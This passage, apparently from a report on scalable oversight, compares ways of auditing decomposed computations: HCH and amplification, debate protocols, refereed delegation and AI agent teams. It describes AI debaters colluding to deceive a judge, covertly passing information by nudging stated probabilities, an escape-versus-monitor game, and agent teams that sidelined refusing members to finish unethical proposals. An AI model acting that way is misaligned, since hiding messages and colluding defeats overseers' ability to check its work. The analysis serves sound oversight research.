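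An outside auditor who reads whole sentences could audit the system, but would be a high-bandwidth overseer, exposed to any attack the sentences contain. The auditor could reduce this danger by reading only the outputs that matter, or by having several people read them separately. Neither precaution would provide the guarantee that comes from testing every input in advance.

### Compromises and competition

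Saunders thought a version of high-bandwidth oversight could already be built in 2018. Low-bandwidth oversight would first require solving several hard problems, including how to split tasks into tiny pieces safely and how to define "corrigible" precisely. He warned readers not to credit one system with the advantages of both. A group of people who read ordinary text and use common sense seems plausible, but Christiano's hopes for security rested mainly on the low-bandwidth version. Seeing the difference made Saunders more nervous about whether the plan would work.

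Another alignment researcher thought AI systems built with low-bandwidth oversight would probably cost more or achieve less than systems built without it, which would give developers a strong reason not to use it. The researcher preferred to filter out strange inputs before people read them. This keeps the advantages of reading whole texts, but the auditor has to trust the filter to catch attacks nobody has seen before.

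A commenter on Saunders's article suggested using high-bandwidth overseers once, to design the low-bandwidth system. This might be safer because a smaller computation exposes people to fewer inputs. If one input in 10¹⁸ corrupts its reader, a computation with 10¹⁵ steps has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one, while a computation with 10²⁰ steps almost certainly will. But if the high-bandwidth overseers are corrupted, their design could contain the attack and corrupt the auditors who read it.

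### Why researchers rarely discuss the idea now

Christiano published his proposal for security amplification in 2016. He later added a note saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution could not work on its own. A reader later searched LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate took place, and found only one passing mention of either term in three years. The reader asked whether researchers no longer thought the problem was important, had run out of ideas, or were too few. Another reader replied that the proposal sounded like building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy as a whole would not necessarily behave well.

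A shortage of examples may have contributed. A commenter on Saunders's article had asked for complete worked examples of meta-execution but was reluctant to write one, expecting to get stuck and not know whether the task was impossible or just difficult. Christiano had tried the procedure in a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

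In November 2025, Wei Dai included iterated distillation and amplification in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of the AI risk problems he has tried to make clearer to other people. He offered the list as a partial guide to what researchers, company leaders and governments may still need explained to them.

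## If every step is safe, is the whole computation safe?

Even if an auditor has tested every input that a worker could receive and found no attack, the workers could still do harm together. The harm can come from how their answers combine or from how somebody uses the result, and the workers may not know what the result is.

### A translation that nobody understood

*The Game* (Dneprov, 1961) describes 1,400 young mathematicians who sit in a stadium for about four hours and pass binary numbers to one another. The narrator has to cut each number down to its first four digits, so 111010 becomes 1110. The next day, the professor in charge asks what they were doing, and people guess that it was a test of attention or of binary codes. They had actually acted as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer, and translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, which none of them knew.

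One word was garbled, apparently because a bored student had left early. Anyone who read the finished sentence could see the error, but nobody in the stadium could have worked out what the sentence was about. If the professor had given them a military order to translate, the narrator would still have shortened 111010 to 1110, and an auditor would still have marked the step correct.

Dneprov wrote the story to persuade readers that machines do not think. Daily Nous' *Did a Story about a Computer Made of Humans* notes that it resembles the philosopher John Searle's later "Chinese room", in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

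The story also suggests a limit to making steps smaller. An engineer can build any computer program from parts as simple as an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Some programs are dangerous even though no single gate is. One critic of amplification argues that if each person does only as much as a gate, the safety of the steps is no evidence that the whole is safe. If each person does more, the critic argues, the plan depends on splitting hard problems among people who can pass on only a little of what they know.

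### Labels for Project Maven

In 2017, crowd workers helped build a military system without knowing it. Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to help Air Force analysts sort drone video and choose targets. According to The Intercept (2019), Google sent images to the crowd work company CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, whose workers identified the objects in them. An account executive at the company confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could reveal their names but usually stayed anonymous.

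Workers on the platform usually received some explanation. One former worker gave the example of drawing boxes around a product "to help machines recognize it". An explanation like this can be true and still leave out what a worker would most want to know.

Checking the labels would not have revealed the purpose either. Suppose an auditor thinks a job is nine times as likely to be for a mapping company as for an army, and both customers would want the same labels. However many labels the auditor checks, the odds remain nine to one. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the workers' accuracy, but it provides evidence about the purpose only if the two customers would have asked for different work.

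Google's employees found out about the project and protested. Several resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The crowd workers had no such opportunity while doing the work. No one can tell how many would have refused, and the account executive said he was unaware of any complaints from them after the news came out.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A property is compositional if a system has it whenever all of its parts do. Being made of wood is compositional, since a table built only from wooden parts is wooden, but being light is not, since a table with enough light parts is heavy.

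*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a very short proof that agents who are each safe alone can be unsafe together. One agent has a capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and a forbidden result *f* requires both. For example, suppose one clerk can add suppliers to a company's payment system and another can approve payments to any supplier on the list. Neither clerk alone can pay an invented supplier, but together they can.

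To find out what a group can reach, an auditor starts with the set of capabilities it already has. The auditor then adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The final set is called the closure, written cl. With the single rule that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*,

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

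Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. His company has a provisional patent on methods for checking them, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

A computer can work out the closure quickly, even for a large group, and the auditor doesn't have to try every pair of workers. However, the auditor needs a complete list of the rules. If the list omits a way that two harmless capabilities combine, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the group is safe. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems that used several tools and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Such combinations are common, though the figure does not show how often they are dangerous.

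*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that send each other numbers. Two agents that are each safe on every input when run alone can still form an unsafe system together. An auditor can test the whole group as one large agent, but the number of cases grows rapidly with the size of the group. If each worker can be in any of 1,000 states, ten workers can be in 10³⁰ combinations of states, which is far too many to test.

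Engineers know this problem from accidents in which no part broke. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, found that in five accidents the components mostly worked as specified but behaved disastrously in combination. The Mars Polar Lander, launched in 1999, was probably lost this way. Each leg had a sensor to detect touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this in the software requirements. The software probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

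A test of the complete lander could have exposed the problem, but the sensors were miswired, so the false signals did not show up. Nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring.

Redundancy would not have helped, because a second copy of the software would have done the same thing. Redundancy failed this way on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when the main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected number and both shut down, as their designers had intended.

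### A team of AI agents compared with one

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a team. They gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams in which the same model played several roles. Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal, and were based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were to write software. In one of these, the cheapest way to run an intensive care unit was to miss some patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

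The teams met the business goals better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. An AI grader scored the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from those Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. Some of this difference arose because single agents refused more often and received top marks for refusing, but without the refusals it was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also preferred the single agents' ethics.

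Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the records. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct those that misbehaved. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued with those that were willing, so its objection was unlikely to affect the final proposal.

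On a crowd platform, a step that one worker declines can go to another. If 90 per cent of workers would refuse a step, the coordinator needs to ask only ten on average to find one who will do it. An audit trail that stores only answers will show one ordinary step. If it also stores refusals, the auditor can see that about nine people turned the work down and ask why.

Simple forms of review did not close the gap between teams and single agents. However, Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics, and they do not claim that every model or team behaves this way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and notes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that testing a single agent is a poor way to predict how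 a team will behave, but it does not prove that perfectly aligned agents would form a harmful team. It also does not show whether groups of people would go wrong in the same way.

### How a group of well-meaning people could go wrong

Christiano considered this question for HCH-like groups in which every member is corrigible. He thought the group as a whole might still not be corrigible, and described two ways this could happen.

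One danger is that the group may favour certain ideas without anyone intending it. Suppose workers pass on advice to one another, as Ought's relay players did in their shared notes. Suppose also that readers copy each instance of one piece of advice into an average of 1.1 later messages, and each instance of another into 0.9. After 50 rounds, the first is about 117 times as common as at the start, while the second has almost disappeared. Advice that includes a request to pass it on, like a chain letter, can therefore spread faster than more useful advice.

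Besides bad advice, Christiano worried that patterns which spread in this way might eventually pursue goals of their own, against the interests of the people the group serves. He did not give an example, and the success of chain letters is only weak evidence that anything so elaborate would develop.

An auditor who looks at one step at a time would see only a worker repeating plausible advice. With the full audit trail, the auditor could count how often each passage appears and investigate the ones that spread fastest. Counting passages would miss an idea that workers express in different words each time. Christiano thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with the problem, since both can be applied to groups as well as individuals. But he thought researchers lacked the tools to analyse the problem.

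The other danger is that questions that are harmless on their own may be harmful in combination. A worker asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to that description. Each question is reasonable, but together they make the group pursue the values described, which may not be the user's.

Suppose a woman asks such a group to look after her money until the end of the year. The top worker splits the task into four steps and gives each one to a different person.

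| Question | What the worker sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the user want? | Her recent messages, which are all about saving for a house | [v]: as much in savings as possible by December |
| What could we do with her money? | Her accounts and the bank's terms | Three plans |
| How much would each plan save? | The three plans | £3,000, £4,000 and £4,500 |
| Which plan is best according to [v]? | [v] and the three amounts | The third |

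The third plan locks all her spare money in an account that nobody can open until December. It saves the most partly because she can't spend the money on anything else. If she needs a dentist in October, or changes her mind, she can't get the money back.

An auditor who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing wrong. The first worker summarised the messages fairly, the second listed real options, the third did the sums correctly and the fourth chose the largest number. None of them decided to take control away from the user. If five workers did each step, they would probably all give the same answer.

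The fault lies in the connection between the first and last steps. The first step produced a summary of what she had written about, and the worker at the last step treated it as a complete account of what she wanted. An auditor who follows [v] from one step to the other can see this, and can see that nobody asked her to confirm the summary or approve the plan.

The incomplete summary would have done little harm if the group had considered only the first two plans, but a wider search makes the problem worse. Suppose one possible plan in 100 scores higher than all the ordinary ones by sacrificing something that [v] leaves out. A group that considers three plans will find such a plan about 3 per cent of the time, but one that considers 300 will find one 95 per cent of the time. For the same reason that 300 checks were enough to find rare errors in an audit, a group that considers 300 plans will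 probably find one that scores well because of what the summary omits.

Christiano thought preventing this would take more than good sense. The people who split the questions would need to know which kinds of optimisation make a group stop being corrigible, and avoid triggering them. He thought very cautious people might already manage this, but he mainly hoped for progress in the theory.

### What could trust in HCH rest on?

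If the workers' good intentions are not enough to make HCH safe, people need another reason to trust it. Saunders described three ways HCH could work, each with its own argument for safety.

In the first, the workers are ordinary people, like those on Mechanical Turk. The argument for safety is that a typical worker, whom Saunders calls Bob, means well, reasons as people usually do, and writes in ordinary language, so others can read his messages.

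In the second, a team of AI safety researchers replaces Bob with a table. The team writes down 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each question, it writes the subquestions to ask and a short piece of code that combines the answers.

In the third account, Bob remains but gets a manual on splitting questions safely. The researchers test how people like him use it, and they monitor his work. Saunders compares this with translation. Nobody could write down German translations of every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them.

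| Basis for trust | What an auditor would examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary well-meaning workers | Workers' motives and judgement, and the messages they write | Nobody has planned how the whole will behave |
| A table of approved answers | Every entry, the code, and tests or proofs about the whole | The authors may have missed a problem |
| A manual and trained workers | The manual, the experiments behind it, and whether workers follow it | The authors may have missed a problem, or workers may misread the manual |

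Saunders thought the explanation based on ordinary workers was incomplete. He thought such a system might be safer than a computation with no people in it, but he would not trust it as it grew. The workers might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. In the savings example, the workers chose the locked account despite their good intentions. A manual could have required them to ask the user before choosing a plan she couldn't reverse.

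Wei Dai objected that the table and the manual remove one reason some people had liked Christiano's approach, which was that well-meaning humans might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. If workers only look up answers or follow a manual, researchers must once again notice and solve every important problem before they build the system.

Saunders partly agreed. He replied that the manual preserves some human judgement, since a worker can understand a question with a typing error that a table could not handle. But he conceded that workers who see only very small inputs have little chance to notice mistakes. People writing a table could add versions of each question with common typing errors, or a thousand extra questions that check whether something has gone wrong, but these would protect only against the kinds of mistake they had thought of.

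The table would be the easiest of the three to inspect entry by entry, but checking each entry would not show how entries behave in combination, and 100 million entries form far too many pairs for people to test. The auditor would need a proof about how the entries behave together, or a way to limit which entries can lead to which others.

Another reader worried that meanings would drift as they passed from worker to worker, because each worker understands words slightly differently. Saunders thought definitions and examples in the manual could reduce this. An auditor could check for drift by sending the same term down several branches of the tree and comparing what the workers at the bottom take it to mean.

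Real workers also don't have to be isolated from the people who run the system. One researcher expects developers to coach their contractors, discuss difficult cases with them and monitor any consistent difference between what the contractors do and what the developers want. A critic replied that workers might disagree with the task but give the expected answers to keep their place on the project. An AI system trained on those answers could learn from people who were hiding their real views. An auditor could ask workers about their disagreements separately and promise that honest answers would not affect their pay.

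### Auditing the plan, the requests and the purpose

The decomposition is the first thing to audit above the level of single steps. The auditor reads the whole plan and checks what each answer will be used for. In the savings example, the auditor would check every place where an estimate of someone's wishes is used in a search for the best action. A coordinator could require the user's approval at each one, and a program could flag any graph where an approval is missing. However, the program would need a way to identify which answers describe wishes, and a worker may see only a label such as [v].

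When workers plan as they go, the auditor cannot approve the whole plan beforehand. Instead, the coordinator can ask for a short explanation each time someone creates a branch, and the auditor can check it against the original task. Work on an important branch could wait for approval.

Someone also has to be responsible for the whole computation. Leveson describes a 1999 rocket launch that put a satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong number in the flight software. Several people worked on preparing such numbers, but each fully understood only their own part, and the investigators could not find anyone in charge of the entire process. Before a computation begins, an auditor can ask who can explain how it works from beginning to end. That person will see far more than any worker, so the protection that comes from small inputs will not apply to them.

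Shen and colleagues note earlier findings that people can misuse AI systems by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. An auditor therefore needs to examine related requests together, but cannot compare every combination by hand. A job with 1,000 requests contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. It is more practical to ask the requester for a plan and check that each request fits it. A request that does not fit may be harmless, but the auditor then knows which request to ask about.

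An auditor can compare what the coordinator told the workers about the job's purpose with the contract, the customer's identity and the place where the results went. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. Telling them would also help an audit, because workers who know the purpose can object to it or report work that doesn't match it.

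The data company Appen shows how difficult such an audit can be. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that Appen received US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020 while telling its workers little about the purpose of their tasks. One worker, a Somali refugee in Kenya, transcribed short, unconnected recordings and wondered with his friends what they were for. The platform even hid the project manager's name. A manager of Somali-language teams said he, too, did not always know how clients would use the work.

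The reporters could not find out whether this worker's transcriptions went to the military. Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, wants companies to tell workers who the client is and what the work is for. Otherwise, she says, workers may discover later that they have put others in danger.

Even an honest explanation may go out of date. Appen built collections of speech and text that it could sell to different customers, so work done for one purpose could later serve another. To rule this out, an auditor would have to follow the data long after the last worker had finished. The reporters tried to trace some of Appen's contracts by asking US military units for records. Most units did not reply or said they had nothing relevant, and one sent 720 pages with all the text blacked out.

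## How does this compare with other ways of overseeing work while seeing little of it?

An auditor who has time to read only part of a computation must choose which part. Suppose a coordinator splits a question in two, splits each half in two, and continues for 20 levels. The resulting tree has 1,048,576 steps at the bottom, where people answer small questions directly, and 1,048,575 steps above them, where people combine two answers into one. Suppose also that one worker's mistake has made the final answer wrong.

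### One error among two million steps

For example, each step at the bottom could be the amount on an invoice, and each step above could be the sum of two amounts. The final answer would then be the total a company owes.

An auditor who judges every step must read 2,097,151 steps, which takes more than 17 years of full-time work at one minute per step. If the auditor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good steps, the real error will be mixed in with about 21,000 false alarms.

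A random sample of 300 steps contains the error about once in 7,000 attempts. Even if the sample has no errors, the tree could still contain about 20,000.

An overseer who reads just the final answer finds the error only if the answer looks wrong. If the invoices average £500, the total is about £524 million. Typing £540 instead of £450 changes that total by £90, which nobody would notice. If the worker typed £450 million instead, the total would nearly double, and somebody who knows the business would probably ask why.

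A dispute can find either mistake. It needs two parties who know the whole computation, one to defend the total and one to challenge it. The defender states the totals for the two halves of the tree. If the final total is wrong, then one of the halves or their addition must be wrong, so the challenger can always object to one of these. If the challenger objects to a half, the defender splits it again. After at most 20 moves, they disagree about a single addition or invoice, which the overseer checks.

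The overseer can read little only because the two parties to the dispute have read a great deal. Each dispute finds one error, which is enough to reject a result, but correcting ten separate errors takes ten disputes.

Since the outcome now depends on one judgement, it makes sense to have nine people judge that step and take the majority vote. Having nine people judge every step in the tree would take about 19 million judgements.

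### Disputes between machines

Computer scientists developed this method for people who rent computing power from firms they don't trust. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a client that gives the same program to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. A majority vote would need most of them to be honest. When two servers report different results, the method works as follows:

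1. The referee, who may be the client, asks each server for a commitment, in the form of a short code calculated from the entire contents of its memory halfway through the program.
2. If the codes match, the servers first diverged in the second half of the program. If they differ, the servers diverged in the first half.
3. The referee asks about the middle of that half, and continues until one step is left. A program of two million steps takes about 21 rounds.
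4. Both servers began this step with the same memory and ended it with different memory. The referee carries out the step and rejects any server that got it wrong.

*Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain jointly), explains that the client accepts an answer at once if both servers give it, because it assumes that one of them is honest. If the servers collude or share a fault, no dispute begins and the client accepts the wrong answer. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), once a client catches one party lying, it relies on the other party's answers. That would be rash with human workers, because even a careful person can be wrong.

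*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to training AI models, where memory may hold many gigabytes. The servers save the state of the model at widely spaced points. If their results differ, they rerun only the disputed stretch, saving the state at more points within it. With 20 saved points at each level, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

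This works only if honest servers get exactly the same result, and rounding can prevent that. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips may add in different orders, so Arun and colleagues fixed the order, which made a small language model take about 60 per cent longer to run or train. Including the second server, the method still took less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, whereas a cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much.

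Nobody can fix the order in which people think, and two honest workers may give the same occupation different codes. A search for the first difference between their work would stop there instead of at the mistake that spoiled the result. Such a search is better suited to the coordinator's part of a human computation. If the coordinator stores every answer, as TurKit does, two parties can each replay the program, and a referee can settle any difference by running the one line where they first differ.

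### Disputes judged by a person

In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges their final disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it, and the opponent objects to a line of the trace that relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge only has to check the version, not the rest of the code.

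In theory, the judge can settle a debate by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's reading in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose every step in the tree has a yes-or-no answer. Under one set of rules, the debaters take turns choosing a branch, and the judge reads their 20 choices and the answer at the bottom, 21 bits in total. Under another, one debater writes down the answer to every step and the other points to a wrong one. The judge reads 21 bits to identify that step among two million, then three more for its answer and the two answers it combines, 24 bits in total. If the result depends on every answer at the bottom of the tree, no fixed set of rules lets the judge read fewer than 20 bits.

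Counting bits leaves out the time the judge needs to understand the question. For example, a single bit can record whether a clause in a contract is enforceable, but the judge may have to read several other clauses to decide. Ought's judges often went wrong when the evidence they needed was outside their step. A debater can bring in the missing passage if the rules allow it. But the judge is then exposed to whatever the debaters write, unlike Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only inputs that an auditor could test in advance.

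These results also assume debaters with unlimited ability, and a challenger with limited ability may choose the wrong branch. If the error is at the bottom of the tree, the challenger has to choose correctly 20 times in a row.

| Challenger's accuracy at each split | Chance of reaching the error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 50% (guessing) | about 1 in a million |

A challenger who guesses where the error is does no better than an auditor who picks one invoice at random. The method needs someone who can locate the error, and knowing that one exists is not enough.

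### When neither side can find the error

A dishonest debater may be able to split an easy question into parts so that one part is false and nobody can tell which. The researcher Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

Her example is a whole number made by multiplying two very large primes. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one is not. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, and the honest debater has to find it to win. That would be easy for a small number such as 8,051, which is divisible by 83, but nobody knows a fast enough method when the primes are hundreds of digits long. The RSA encryption system depends on this difficulty. The honest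 debater therefore has to pick a range at random, and will probably lose.

The judge cannot solve the problem by siding with any challenger who claims there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could make the same claim about a correct argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem is not confined to examples constructed on purpose.

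### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided obfuscated arguments by requiring the debater who defends an answer to write out the complete reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. The challenger reads all of it and points to a wrong step, and people judge only that step. In the invoice example, the challenger has two million steps to check, but each is easy. To show that a huge number is prime by ruling out every possible factor, a debater would have to write out every check, which would take far too long.

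"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater need only limited effort. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win in about *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the original proposal, the honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the reasoning, so people could in principle check a contract of any length by judging a fixed number of its sentences.

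The guarantee assumes that the debaters can produce reasoning that careful people could check from beginning to end. It also assumes that the debaters can predict how people would judge each step, because the challenger cannot ask someone two million times.

A fixed number of judgements can still be large. When people do not always give the same answer to a question, the defender states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. If the challenger objects, the judge collects enough human answers to check the stated probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a formula for how many answers are needed. If small changes in the probabilities at the steps change the probability of the final answer by no more than the same amount, the formula gives a minimum of 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step.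 This is nearly ten times the number of steps in the whole invoice tree.

The formula comes from a proof that covers the worst case, so far fewer judgements might be enough in practice. But relying on the guarantee alone would not save any human work on a computation of this size.

### Betting on where the error is

In prover–estimator debate, the protocol from 2025, the debaters can keep splitting the question, and the challenger no longer has to find the error. The prover splits a claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part, and human judgement settles the last one. The prover is rewarded only for getting the direction right, and the reward is larger the further the estimator was from the truth.

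Suppose the prover claims that all 1,048,576 invoices are correct when one is wrong, and neither debater can find it. The estimator gives each half of the tree a 1 in 2 chance of containing the error, each quarter a 1 in 4 chance, and each invoice a 1 in 1,048,576 chance. Whichever path the prover takes, it will almost certainly end at a correct invoice. The prover can then show only that the estimator was wrong by about one part in a million, so it earns almost nothing from its false claim even though the estimator hasn't found the error.

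Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answers to all the parts and the argument is "stable". An honest estimator can, with effort comparable to the prover's, win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. The effort is comparable only when each split has few parts, because the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

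An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts cannot change the conclusion much. More precisely, if each part differs from its true answer with probability at most ε, the conclusion differs with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For a claim that needs both of two parts to be true, ρ is 2. In a tree of depth *d*, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For the invoices this is 1/2²¹, about one part in two million, so a correct set of invoices and a set with one hidden error produce almost the same rewards. The protocol also rejects any argument that has no stable version, even if it is sound.

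Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected the theorem once, in a July 2026 revision, because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes simpler rules for the same kind of problem. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim, even without knowing which ones those are.

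If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper is enough to reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under these rules, the debater loses automatically for making an argument that fragile.

For any way of combining the parts, the opponent can calculate the probability with which to pick each one. If the debater's answer is wrong, the opponent then picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the same stability measure as before. Over *d* levels, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1/ρ^*d*. The next table compares two trees of about the same size.

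| How the tree combines its parts | Claims at the bottom | ρ | Guaranteed chance that one debate exposes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 levels of 99 parts, each decided by majority, with 66 said to be true | 970,299 | 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 20 levels of 2 parts, both of which must be true | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

In the tree that uses majorities, about 190 debates would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a wrong answer. In the tree where everything must be true, the opponent does no better than picking claims at random from the bottom.

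Better rules would not help much. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about a claim at the bottom is to ask for a judgement of it. The judge and an honest opponent would together need about 940,000 judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time about the second tree. The opponent can make most of these alone, as in doubly-efficient debate, which spares the human judge labour but does not reduce the total.

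The new guarantee is stronger than the one for prover–estimator debate because it applies to every individual question, not just on average. Each debater's best strategy is also to be honest, whatever the other does. But everyone has to agree beforehand on how to combine the parts, and people must be able to tell whether a split is valid, because if they accept a bad one, the debaters may argue perfectly about the wrong parts.

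These results can help a coordinator plan the work. A conclusion supported by many separate pieces of evidence is safer than one that depends on a long chain of reasoning, because it can still hold if a few pieces are wrong. When a long chain is unavoidable, as when adding up invoices, its steps should be easy enough for a challenger to check them all.

### Tests with human and AI judges

The theorems don't show how well real judges would do. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debaters who could read a long article tried to convince a judge with short quotations from it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite these as evidence that debate can help both human and AI judges with reading comprehension. The 2026 study of cognitive biases in debate was less encouraging, because people who explained their verdicts tended to side with the biased debater.

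In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues used AI models for every role. In their debate game, two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a third decided which was right without seeing the source text. The game used 20 questions from each of four collections. On one of these, TruthfulQA, more capable judges were more accurate, while the debaters' ability made little difference. The pattern was similar on two other collections, but on the fourth, neither the judge's nor the debaters' ability made much difference.

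The study also included three other games. In Mafia, players tried to identify a hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a fault in a program and another looked for it. In Wargames, a model played an AI system trying to escape from a company, another played its monitor, and a third narrated the story and decided who won.

Engels and colleagues rated the models in Elo points, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 of winning. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. For each game, they fitted lines relating a model's general rating to its skill as overseer or opponent. They then calculated how often a trusted overseer would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher. They allowed for oversight in stages, where the overseer checks a slightly stronger system,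 which then checks a stronger one. Every stage has to succeed for the oversight to succeed.

Of the four games, debate had the highest calculated success rate, at 51.4 per cent, and Wargames the lowest, at 9.8 per cent. Nobody ran the staged oversight as an experiment, so these rates depend on the fitted lines and on the assumption that each stage is independent of the others. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and models trained to deceive might be better at it.

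The figure for debate is also weak evidence about the 20-move dispute. The debaters exchanged ordinary arguments and did not have to split a claim or name a branch, so the game did not test whether a challenger can follow an error down a tree. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and they warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Nobody would then point out the error, as with two colluding servers.

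### Winning honestly while pursuing something else

A debater who wins with true statements can still choose which ones to make. Suppose any of five sound arguments would settle a question, and three of them mention a rival company's failures. If the debater always chooses from those three, the judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to think less of the rival.

Holland and colleagues studied a version of this problem in doubly-efficient debate. The defender states a probability at each step, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies, so the defender can pass on information unrelated to the question by moving these probabilities slightly up or down, and still win. The amount of information is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the size of each change. A defender who halves the changes needs four times as many rounds to pass on the same amount, and a long debate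 easily provides them.

A proposed partial defence is to test whether the defender's numbers keep deviating in the same direction over a series of recent steps. This gives the judge more work and limits only this strategy.

A debate about whether an answer is correct therefore does not check what the debaters want or what the answer is for. An auditor could hold a separate debate about the purpose, for example about whether a set of labels is meant for an army. That would help only if one debater had evidence about the customer and was willing to present it. CrowdFlower's workers did not know who had ordered their labels, and they could not have found out by debating them.

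### The arrangements side by side

The table gives the overseer's reading for the tree of two million steps, except for refereed delegation, where it is for a program of the same length. "Debate" means the basic form, in which the challenger names a branch at each level.

| Arrangement | What the overseer reads | Who must be honest or capable | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Can purpose be audited? |
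|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging every step | All 2,097,151 steps | Judges who can recognise a wrong step | Wrong steps | Bad plans and harmful combinations of good steps | Only if a step reveals it |
| Random sample | 300 steps | The same judges, and whoever draws the sample | Common errors | A single error, more than 99.9% of the time | Only if a sampled step reveals it |
| Final answer only | One answer | An overseer who knows what is plausible | Answers that look wrong | Plausible wrong answers | Only if the answer reveals it |
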